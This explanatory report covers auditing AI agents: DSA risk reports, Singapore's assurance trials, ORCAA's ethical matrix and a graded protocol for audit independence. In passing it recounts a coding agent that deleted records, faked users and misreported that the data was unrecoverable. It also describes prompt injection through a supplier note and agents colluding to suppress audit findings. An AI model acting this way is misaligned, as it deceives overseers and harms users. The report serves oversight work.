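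X's chatbot, Grok, shows what can happen when a company decides for itself which systems its risk reports cover. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse on the platform. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three earlier risk reports had assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform. Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, after the images had spread. X's latest report acknowledges that AI makes intimate fakes cheaper to produce, but Scott and Jahangir found that it treats them mostly as material made elsewhere.

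An agent auditor should therefore begin by listing everything the system can do, comparing the list with the company's risk assessment, and reporting anything the assessment omits as the first finding. The duty to assess important new functions before launch could also help, if regulators decided that letting a chatbot spend money or send messages counts as a critical change. In the first round, auditors of at least three services, including Google Search, recommended clearer policies on when to do such an assessment, but did not name a function that should have had one.

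The DSA can cover some effects on outsiders. Its list of risks includes media pluralism, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using its right to data to study whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. A publisher can lose readers this way without using the AI, much as a toothpaste maker can lose sales because of how a shopping agent picks products. The DSA's list covers the toothpaste maker's loss less clearly.

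The threshold of 45 million users creates a larger gap. It is based on how many people use a service, but an agent's effects on outsiders depend on how many of its users compete for the same thing. An agent with 20,000 users in one city could take most of the appointments at the city's clinics and still be far too small to need an audit under the DSA. Twenty companies with three million users each would have 60 million users in total, assuming no overlap, and none would need an audit.

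The Commission could consider this in its evaluation of the DSA, which will look at the range of services that the law covers. It asked for evidence on 4 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), the public can respond until 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish by November 2027.

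## Trials of outside assurance for single AI applications

An agent with 20,000 users is far too small to require an audit under the DSA, but its deployer can still invite outsiders to examine it. The consultancy ORCAA, a foundation that belongs to a Singapore government agency, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have each developed a way to do this. Each method involves examining one application where people use it, so it could in principle catch a harmful setting like the clinic agent's double-booking.

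### A scorecard for the whole life of a system

Kim and colleagues, the Carnegie Mellon team, began with the faults of existing tools for responsible AI. Earlier reviews had found that most tools concentrated on technical work, that many were too abstract to use, and that about two thirds offered no evidence that they worked. The team turned these faults into five requirements for an assurance process:

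- It examines both how people built a system and what resulted.
- It covers every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, including the communities it affects.
- It gives the assessor clear instructions.
- It leads to specific recommendations.
- It comes with evidence that it is usable and effective.

Under the prototype, the assessor first finds the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. A grid records how much responsibility each has at each stage. The assessor then interviews them using a prepared list of questions, collects data, code and documents, and fills in a scoring table called a maturity matrix.

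The matrix has 41 subjects, from data sharing to guidance for users. Each gets one score for process and one for outcomes, on a scale of lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor converts the scores into a rating for each stage.

| Scores within a stage | Rating for the stage |
|---|---|
| At least one subject that the assessor couldn't score for lack of access | 1: inadequate access |
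| At least one "lagging" | 2: below baseline expectations |
| No "lagging", but at least one "basic" | 3: meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| All "intermediate" or better | 4: meets best practice |

The whole system gets the rating of its worst stage, so a company can't make up for harm to outsiders with excellent paperwork. But, as with the DSA audits, a single failure decides the overall result, so a missing user guide could produce the same rating as strong evidence of harm. Readers would learn more from the 82 individual scores than from the overall rating.

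The order of the ratings also creates a loophole. A company that expects a 2 could withhold one unrelated document and get a 1, which looks more like a dispute over access than a failure. The report template includes every score, so a careful reader could still find the failure if the company publishes the report.

### Evidence that benefits outweigh harms

One of the 41 subjects is external impact, meaning a system's social, environmental, cultural and political effects outside the organisation. The top scores for this subject require showing that the system does more good than harm, which neither New York's hiring law nor the DSA requires.

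The process score depends on whether the team considered who would gain and lose, how the effects might change over time, which effects might be unintended, and how to measure them. The outcome score depends on the evidence.

| Outcome score | What the assessor must find |
|---|---|
| Lagging | Strong evidence that the expected benefits do not outweigh the harms, but the project went ahead |
| Basic | Some reason to think that the benefits outweigh the harms, but no plan to reduce the harms |
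| Intermediate | Strong evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, considering most of distribution, change over time and unintended effects, but no plan to reduce the harms |
| Industry-leading | Strong reason to believe that the benefits outweigh the harms, considering all of these, and a strong plan to reduce the harms |

The agents in the earlier clinic example would be hard to score. They let the clinic see three more patients but left the 90 people without agents with a worse chance of being seen. The assessor has to consider this distribution, but the matrix has no rule for weighing their loss against the other ten patients' gain, so the score depends on the assessor's own idea of social benefit.

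There is also no score for an application whose effects nobody knows. "Lagging" requires strong evidence of a bad balance, while "basic" requires some reason to expect a good one. Assessors have neither for most new agents, and might well give them "basic" because the developer has a plausible story. A separate "unknown" score would be more accurate.

The criterion belongs to the first stage of a system's life, when a team is still deciding what to build, so it mostly assesses predicted effects. A second subject, in the testing stage, covers who benefits and who is harmed, and its top score requires plans to monitor for unexpected results. The deployment stage has subjects for monitoring and for responding to harm, but no impact assessment. This omission seems a mistake. In the French job experiment, participants' advantage had disappeared by 12 months, which no assessment before launch could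 have measured.

### What the early tests found

Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The team interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second.

They had very little evidence about external impact. They did not collect data, performance results or documentation from either system, although the assessor is supposed to use such material to score outcomes. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing. One user of the housing tool wanted concrete information on its effects but had no way to get any, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand the interview questions "at all". The protocol has only two main questions for affected communities, on how the model might affect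 them and what part they play in assessing its impact.

The interviews were much better at revealing how projects go wrong inside an organisation. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the employees who would use it, and it never went into service. Kim and colleagues conclude that assurance may be most valuable early, when problems are cheaper to fix and the people who made the decisions are still there. Their conclusion is persuasive for a tool that nobody wants, but less so for effects on outsiders, which mostly appear once people use the tool.

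Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most found the process sound and easy to learn. One thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it. The researchers found these experts through their own contacts and referrals, and describe the results as exploratory. They would need to follow many organisations for years to find out whether the process improves AI systems. The accountancy firm PwC, which sells AI testing, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the work.

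### Singapore pairs deployers with testers

PwC was also one of the testers in a larger trial, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the pilot's rules. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, and had to test the application itself, not just the model inside it. Testers were to run technical tests, not check compliance with procedures.

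The pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation, sixteen of the applications were already in use, including an airport's chatbot, a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and software for screening job candidates. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff, and twelve had a person review or take part in the work.

Deployers were most interested in accuracy, compliance with rules and content safety. AI Verify Foundation's *Technical testing of GenAI applications across industries* (2025) also lists unfair bias and reputational damage among the five risks tested most. Bias tests and some compliance rules can protect outsiders such as job candidates, but a deployer that chooses which risks to test has little reason to choose one that harms only other people.

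Few of the applications were agents. The clearest example is CheckMate, a volunteer-run service in Singapore that checks suspicious messages. People forward a message on WhatsApp, and the agent searches the web, visits pages and scans links until it is confident enough to write a short verdict. AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) describes how Advai, a British testing firm, examined it:

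1. CheckMate chose the main risks: inaccurate verdicts, subtle changes that could make a scam look genuine, attacks that could bring down the service, and harmful output.
2. Advai ran 450 prompts from existing and in-house test sets.
3. Its experts wrote another 386 prompts designed to make the agent fail.
4. A language model produced 380 variations, which Advai ran repeatedly, for a total of 1,112 queries.
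5. People and automated tools graded the answers.

Advai spent 137 hours on the work, including 115 on human evaluation. CheckMate resisted many kinds of attack, and Advai attributed much of this to its design. For example, CheckMate reviews inputs and outputs separately and doesn't hold long conversations in which an attacker could gradually weaken its resistance. The standard test sets were a poor guide to its robustness. The published case study doesn't give CheckMate's error rate.

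CheckMate also affects people who never use it. If it labels a small shop's genuine message a scam, the shop may lose a customer and not find out why. The case study defines misclassification as the agent verifying a harmful fake message, which hurts the user. The broader accuracy test may have caught genuine messages labeled as scams, but the case study doesn't report that error separately. An auditor assessing effects on non-users would want both error rates.

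### Lessons from the pilot

The AI Verify Foundation concludes from the pilot that testers should focus on the risks that matter in the particular setting, expect to create their own test data, examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and take care when using one language model to grade another.

The third lesson is especially relevant to agents, and the foundation calls such checks necessary for them. Yet Advai and CheckMate tested only inputs and outputs. An agent can reach the right verdict after sending a user's private message to a website that should not have received it, and a tester who reads only the verdict would miss this.

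Tests reported by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, independently support the caution about AI graders. Two models disagreed with people about the safety of agents' actions roughly 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages the models were more lenient than the people. An auditor who relied on such a grader could report an agent as safer than it was.

The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) says that each test lasts up to three months and does not lead to regulatory approval. The Sandbox's list of risks is longer than the pilot's list of main concerns and includes a lack of human oversight and effects on health and safety. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).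 That total matches the pilot's 17 applications plus 13 newer ones, which include a hiring agent and an accounting application that uses agents.

Participants must publish some details of their tests, but the AI Verify Foundation tells them they can leave out the results. This probably makes companies more willing to take part. It also means that readers can learn from the case studies how to test an application, but may not learn whether the application tested was any good.

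Another Singapore trial, with Google, focused on agents that operate a computer as a person would. *AI Agents* (2026), from the country's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), describes three uses over about four months: checking government websites, testing chatbots for safety, and helping people apply for social assistance. The third agent guided applicants through complicated forms. The agency's summary identifies risks to privacy, security and human oversight, but gives no figures on who received assistance. If the budget were fixed, an auditor would also need to know whether applicants with an agent received money that would otherwise have gone to people without one.

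### What Singapore expects of deployers

On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the four steps for deployers:

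- assess the risks and limit the agent's powers
- make people accountable at critical points
- apply technical controls throughout the agent's life
- help users act responsibly, through transparency and training.

For the clinic agent, the deployer might allow one booking per patient, name a manager to be accountable for mistakes, and log every action. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds that users should at least know what an agent can do, which data it can access and their own responsibilities. None of the four headings mentions outsiders, although a deployer could count other patients' longer waits among the risks.

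The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA updated the framework in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update covers systems of several agents, agents from other suppliers, and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily). An auditor could draw criteria from the framework, but would have to turn advice such as "limit the agent's powers" into specific tests that an application could fail.

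### A matrix of people and worries

ORCAA, the auditing firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, starts an audit by considering the people an application could hurt. In a statement to the US Senate, O'Neil said the first question of an audit is "For whom could this fail?" The firm answers it with a table called the Ethical Matrix, adapted from a method in bioethics.

*Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article from ORCAA in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains how to fill in the table. Each group that the application affects gets a row. The auditor asks representatives of each group how the application could fail or help them, and their answers become the columns. The auditor then colours each cell red if someone could suffer grave harm or the application breaks a firm rule such as a law, yellow if there is a lesser worry, and green if the group is getting what it wants. The auditor chooses the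 colour by considering how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly.

Suppose a broadband company has a customer-service agent on its website that answers complaints, grants refunds and books engineers' visits. A small matrix for it might look like this.

| Group | Wrong answers and refunds | Wait for an engineer | Personal data | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who use the agent | Yellow: some lose money they are owed | Green: the agent takes the earliest visit | Red: a leak could expose bank details | No concern |
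| Customers who telephone, often because their connection is down | No concern | Red: the early visits have gone | Red: the agent can read their accounts too | No concern |
| Call-centre staff | Yellow: they deal with the angry customers | Yellow: more complaints about delays | No concern | Yellow: 20 people lose their jobs, but other call centres are hiring |
| The company | Yellow: refunds paid in error | Green: fewer calls about bookings | Red: a leak could break the law | Green: lower wage costs |

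The second column shows a conflict that a website satisfaction survey would miss. The people who most need an engineer can't get online to use the agent. The auditor could monitor this by comparing waits for equally serious faults. There would be a warning if telephone customers waited a day longer, and a requirement to reserve visits for them if the gap reached three days. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the method, also includes deciding who will measure, which matters here because the company has the records.

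A more conventional test would probably cover less of the table. AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* reports that testers in Singapore's Sandbox checked a customer-service chatbot for invented answers, data leaks, undesirable content, manipulation, and remarks on sensitive subjects such as religion and royalty. These tests are sensible, but none would detect longer queues or job losses.

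### One use at a time

An article in MIT Sloan Management Review argues that auditors should examine language models "one use case at a time", starting with the highest-stakes uses. The same algorithm can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. In a paper on auditing policy, ORCAA gives the example of an employer who uses an algorithm's output as a pretext for not hiring someone, and argues that an audit of this use would look very different from an audit of another use.

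The pilot supports this. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an office helpdesk can, and because of CheckMate's design, standard test results poorly predicted its behaviour.

But some effects appear only when many companies use agents, and the jobs column shows how auditing one company at a time can get them wrong. The auditor coloured the loss of 20 jobs yellow because other call centres were hiring. Suppose 100 companies in the same city install similar agents and each cuts 20 jobs. Each auditor might reasonably write that the staff could find work at the other 99. Together the auditors would have approved the loss of 2,000 jobs, and none of the companies would be hiring. More careful audits wouldn't help unless the auditors knew what the other companies were planning.

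The claim therefore seems right about where to look for harm, but separate audits do not seem to be enough. One remedy is for every audit to record which model the agent uses, how many people it serves and what happened to jobs and waiting times, so that a regulator can add up the figures. Another is to draw up a matrix for a whole market, such as call-centre work in one city, with each company's agent as one influence among many.

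Singapore is better placed than most to try the first remedy, because AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* already gathers the 30 cases in one place. But nobody can add up results that participants haven't published. Even published results would be hard to add up, because testers use different methods. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the pilot's participants wanted standards under which two testers of the same system would get the same result. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit testers, which may make methods more consistent. The programme would also need a common list of effects on outsiders, because testers using the same methods could all miss the same effects.

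### Who gets a row

The choice of groups can decide the result before anyone collects evidence. An unintended example is in MIT Sloan Management Review's article, which sketches a matrix for Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association took down in 2023 after it gave harmful diet advice. The rows are for website visitors, visitors with eating disorders, the association, the chatbot's developer, and health professionals. Tessa was supposed to replace a telephone helpline, and the association laid off the five paid employees who staffed it. The matrix has no row for these employees, but it lists the saving from their departure as a benefit to the association.

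The sketch is only a thought experiment, and the article emphasises that a real matrix would require interviews and later revisions. It also concedes that auditors can't always identify every group at the start or find someone to represent every point of view. Still, the article mentions the layoffs a few paragraphs earlier, so the omission shows how easily auditors can leave out the people who lose from an application, even when they know about them. In DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix*, O'Neil says the matrix "shows you who is in power", and this applies equally to the people who draw it up.

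A legislature can make some of the choices instead. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using algorithms to discriminate unfairly on grounds such as race, religion, sex and disability. Each protected group therefore got a row when ORCAA helped the state's insurance regulator apply the law. The regulator began with race and ethnicity in life insurance. Its draft rule required insurers to compare approvals and prices across races, controlling for the type and size of the policy and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant gap in approval rates of more than five percentage points would trigger further tests.

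An insurer can't remove an inconvenient group from that list, but the law names only groups that legislators had in mind, and those will never include "customers whose broadband is down". For an agent, the auditor could start with the groups that the law protects, add those that the deployer and users suggest, and publish the list before testing begins. Anyone left out could then ask to be added. The auditor should also look for people who are unlikely to ask. One way might be to trace what the agent obtains for its users, such as an engineer's visit, and find out who would otherwise have had it.

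## A protocol for grading the independence of an agent audit

An auditor who lists every group an agent affects can still reach the wrong conclusion. The company might control the auditor, the auditor's software might make the same mistakes as the agent, or someone might have edited the logs. In a protocol first published in September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of these risks. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

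| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the agent | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | The same model, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The same organisation, through a second team | Some tools, filters or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or provider, who controls the logs |
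| 2 | A separate firm that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody after sealing, but the provider could have sealed a false record |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Nobody, unless they broke into the protected hardware that produced the record |

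Sealing a record here means signing it digitally and giving a fingerprint of it to an outside witness, so that any later change can be detected. Ghanem and Al-Bander write the grades in the order of the columns. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the agent's own model and relies on the agent's account of itself, the auditor gets (3, 0, 0) and an overall grade of 0.

The agent's own account deserves its score of 0. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research to warn that agents can give reasons that did not drive their actions and write reports that conceal failures. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) recounts how a coding agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage, and wrongly told its user that the data could not be recovered.

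Giving a hired firm a 2 seems more generous. Before the 2008 financial crash, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their packages of loans. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank that disliked a rating could take its business to a more compliant agency. Large online platforms have the same option because they choose and pay their own auditors under the DSA.

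### The seven steps

The protocol works for an audit by people, by AI agents or by both.

1. The auditor lists the agent's identities, tools, permissions and memory, and the systems it can change. An auditing agent gets a list of its own.
2. The auditor maps who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party. This map determines the grade for control.
3. The auditor records which model, tools, safety filters and hosting each side uses, which determines the grade for shared technology.
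4. The auditor collects the evidence and grades every record that the conclusion depends on. The lowest of these becomes the evidence grade.
5. The auditor tests the agent with realistic tasks and attacks, using technology at least one grade away from the agent's own.
6. A named person, who has the authority to withhold an opinion, decides what the evidence shows. AI can gather evidence and suggest explanations, but it can't issue the opinion.
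7. The auditor publishes the opinion with all three grades and the minimum that applies to an agent of that risk.

The proposed minimums are (1, 1, 1) for low-risk agents, (2, 2, 2) for high-risk ones and (3, 2, 3) where safety is critical. Ghanem and Al-Bander call them placeholders until somebody has measured how well audits at each grade perform.

An outsider can check much of this work, for example by comparing the map with contracts and payment records or by regrading a sample of the evidence. If a company won't disclose what its agent runs on, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1. The disclosure has to cover what is actually running, because a product's name and version may not be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off.

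Auditing agents need checking too. Practitioners in a study of AI-assisted testing wanted to know how reliably the tool detected failures and whether its attacks were up to date, and *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends evaluating such tools regularly and recording their versions. People who have used AI to read agents' records share the concern, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

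### Why two AI systems may count as one opinion

Suppose an agent and its auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1% of faults. But the same trick may fool two systems built on the same model. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that the agent and the auditor, respectively, miss a fault, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if unrelated to 1 if identical.

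chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of problems, the square root is 0.09, so the chance that both miss a given problem is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. That chance is 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. It rises to 10% when ρ is 1, and the auditor then catches nothing that the agent missed.

Adding more auditors helps less than one might expect. If the misses of n auditors all have correlation ρ with one another, the group is worth this many independent auditors:

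effective votes = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand auditors are worth no more than two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth about two independent votes, from which Ghanem and Al-Bander work out the correlation:

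2 = 9 ÷ (1 + 8ρ), so 1 + 8ρ = 4.5 and ρ ≈ 0.44

Kohli's own measurements are close to this. The average correlation was 0.39 on the main task, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and 0.44 when the models had to choose the better of two answers, making it equivalent to 1.99. All nine models disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was also hardly more accurate than its best member. Simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people's errors are also correlated, but less strongly.

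One of Kohli's results suggests that using a rival company's model as the auditor helps less than the protocol assumes. Models from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If agents and auditors each missed 10% of faults, at those correlations an auditor from the agent's own family would catch 51% of the agent's misses, and one from a rival company would catch 55%. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume a much larger improvement between their grades 1 and 2, from 29% to 51%.

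The comparison isn't exact, since Kohli had only two same-family pairs, and the gap between same-family and other pairs was about twice as large on the second task. The judges also didn't share tools or safety filters, whereas an agent and its auditor might. Still, the result suggests that buying the auditor's model from another company adds fairly little independence by itself. A grade of 3 is more demanding because it can require a conventional program for the most important checks, such as comparing two bank account numbers, where an agent's arguments can't change the result.

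How much a large panel would miss is also unclear. With correlations like Kohli's and a miss rate of 10%, as many as 4.6% of faults might get past any number of AI reviewers, because they all share the same blind spot. But Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the same correlation could arise if some faults are harder to spot than others. In that case, nine reviewers would together miss only about 0.9% of faults. Measuring pairs of reviewers can't distinguish these possibilities, so a test would need panels of at least three.

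### Three audits of a procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to their imaginary procurement agent, which flags any invoice that doesn't match the order and the delivery receipt. They consider four faults:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note persuades the agent not to flag a mismatch.
- Someone sends a duplicate invoice with different payment details.
- An operator rewrites the log of flagged invoices afterwards.
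- The agent and an auditing agent secretly cooperate to suppress a finding.

In the weakest audit, scored (0, 0, 0), the agent writes a monthly report on its own work. In the next, (1, 0, 1), the company's internal audit team uses a second agent to repeat the checks on the provider's logs. This agent has the same model family and data connections as the first. In the strongest, (2, 3, 3), the company hires an outside firm that uses another vendor's model and a conventional matching program. The agent runs in protected hardware that seals its records.

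In this calculation, the internal audit finds very little, though it sounds respectable. The calculation assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a shared cause, and that the internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds.

1. Shared causes make both agents miss 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 of all faults.
2. Each agent's total miss rate is 0.10, so its separate miss rate q on the other faults must satisfy 0.09 + 0.91q = 0.10. This makes q about 0.011.
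3. Both agents therefore miss 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² ≈ 0.0901 of all faults.
4. The audit matters only for the 0.10 that the first agent missed. The second agent misses 0.0901 ÷ 0.10, or 90.1%, of these and catches 9.9%.
5. The team reports 60% of those, and 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%.

The earlier formula gives the same answer with a correlation of 0.89. The table shows the chance that each audit finds and reports a fault the procurement agent missed.

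| Audit | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report (0, 0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal (1, 0, 1) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| External (2, 3, 3) | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

The internal audit can't detect the last two faults because an operator can alter the logs it depends on. In the external audit, the matching program always catches the duplicate invoice and the seal always exposes a rewritten log, but both figures are 90% because a hired firm in the model reports only 90% of what it finds.

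All these percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements of a real agent or audit. Reasonable changes to the two main assumptions move the 5.9% to between 2.0% and 15.7%, and a less favourable assumption about the external firm's AI lowers the 77.3% to 45.8%. The model also excludes anything that people on the internal team might find by checking invoices themselves.

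Even the range up to 15.7% may be too pessimistic. With Kohli's same-family correlation of 0.44, the internal audit would find and report about 30% of the faults in the first two columns. But an exact copy of the agent's model would probably share more of its mistakes than the related models Kohli tested. Settling this would require planting known faults in real agents and counting the faults that auditors at each grade find, as Ghanem and Al-Bander propose.

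### Is an audit only as good as its lowest grade?

Ghanem and Al-Bander defend the lowest-grade rule by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weakness, such as an auditor who will keep quiet or a log that anyone in the office can edit, however strong the rest of the audit is. They test the rule in their model by calculating each audit's chance of reporting the fault it is worst at finding, since an attacker would choose that one.

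| Audit | Grades | Overall grade | Worst-case chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired firm with the agent's own model | (2, 0, 2) | 0 | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor with the provider's logs | (3, 3, 1) | 1 | 0% |
| Internal team with separate technology and protected evidence | (1, 3, 3) | 1 | 51.6% |
| Minimum for a high-risk agent | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 45.8% |

Averaging the grades would put the regulator's auditor above the high-risk minimum, even though the auditor would never detect a rewritten log. Across all 64 possible combinations of grades, the average overstates the worst-case result 92% of the time, while the lowest grade overstates it 27% of the time. Multiplying the grades overstates it less often than using the lowest grade, in 16% of cases, but understates it more often.

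Using the lowest grade also has a flaw. The internal team does better than an audit that just meets the high-risk minimum, yet it falls short of that minimum because the rule treats a 1 for control as equivalent to a 1 for evidence. In the model, a poor evidence grade can make some faults impossible to detect, whereas an internal team only reports less of what it finds.

The internal team catches 85.9% of the hardest faults and is assumed to report 60% of them. That 60% is a guess, and the ranking depends on it. If the team reported less than about 53%, it would do worse than the high-risk minimum, and the rule would have ranked the two audits correctly. Internal teams may well differ that much in how willing they are to report faults that would embarrass their employers. The overall grade is therefore a useful warning, but a buyer comparing two audits should look at all three grades. New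 York City's hiring law requires less than this, since it defines an independent auditor only by ties to the company.

### What the records have to contain

A good evidence grade is of little use if nobody recorded the right events. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that an agent's records must meet before an auditor can reach a sound verdict. Its example is an agent that reads customer files and sends an email containing information it should have kept private.

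| Condition | What the auditor needs to know | How the record can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | The log lists a database request but not what the agent asked for or received |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to it | The log omits an earlier email that a safety check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Whether it broke a rule | The rule requires approval, and nobody recorded approvals |
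| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | The log names the agent that sent the email but not the one that told it to |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone changed the record | Anyone with access to the database could have edited it |

If the log lacks a detail needed to check a rule, the right verdict is "undecidable", however many other events it contains. An auditor who reports "no violation found" instead is counting missing records as a pass. Even a full list of approvals may not be enough, because, as Huang points out, a user could approve 47 separate operations without seeing where they lead.

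Nian and colleagues also rank how well a record resists tampering. At the lowest level, anyone can change the record unnoticed. The next level is a log that accepts only new entries, followed by one in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that changing one breaks the links after it. At the highest level, digital signatures let outsiders verify the log. Even a signed log doesn't score a 3 in Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, because a company could sign a false entry. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't require them to show tampering.

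Better records needn't slow agents down much. A tool from the same research group checks each action before it runs and signs a record of it, typically adding about 8 milliseconds. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and open-source projects, and that they haven't fully audited a deployed agent.

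Protected records may also allow agents to be checked less often. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to argue that rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance what will be audited.

### Records in several hands

The records may be split among several companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when several agents work together, the deliberation behind a decision is spread across them, and no single log contains all of it.

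*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier three-part proposal that included the outside services agents use. With an identifier, a website or another person could recognise that they were dealing with an agent, and perhaps learn which one and who was responsible for it. Real-time monitoring would flag bad behaviour as it happened, without necessarily storing anything, but could catch only problems recognisable at once. Both the deployer and the outside services could keep activity logs for investigators to examine later.

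For the procurement agent, the company's log might show why it paid an invoice, and the bank's log would show where the money went. An identifier would be even more useful at the clinic, which otherwise can't tell an agent's booking from a patient's. Neither the clinic nor an auditor could compare waiting times without knowing which bookings came from agents. Chan and colleagues also note that some harms are so delayed that logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone.

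### Unaltered is not the same as complete

A record can be protected and still leave out what matters. Certisyn, a company that verifies online records, tried the protocol on its own register of 3,413 public web addresses. It excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A signature on such a file would be valid, and the file could earn a 3 for evidence, but the signature would prove nothing about the part the software never read.

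Ghanem and Al-Bander responded by adding a statement of scope to each important record, covering whether the observation finished, which population the record came from, and what was excluded and why. The statement doesn't affect the grade, because a record's completeness doesn't show whether it is genuine. But without one, the auditor can't use the record to support conclusions about anything beyond its contents. Suppose the procurement agent handled 12,000 invoices in a year and the auditor received a sealed log of 10,000 with no statement of scope. The auditor could report on those 10,000 but not on the agent's work for the whole year.

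An auditing agent that flagged every invoice would catch every fault but be useless, so the protocol requires auditors who have measured their detection rate to publish their false-alarm rate beside it.

### The cost to privacy

Improving these records also makes them more intrusive. Chan and colleagues observe that if agents take over many of people's activities, information about the agents comes close to being information about the people. The clinic agent's log would contain patients' illnesses and travel plans, and sealing the log would make these details harder to correct or erase.

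Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest sealing only the records that the audit's conclusion depends on. That works well when the auditor knows the questions in advance, but less well for effects on outsiders, which may come to light only after the company has deleted the data. Chan and colleagues would also limit who sees what. A researcher studying waiting times could get totals, while an investigator with a good reason could ask for one patient's record. Nian and colleagues accept that they haven't shown which privacy protections would leave enough detail for an audit.

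### Evidence that outsiders hold

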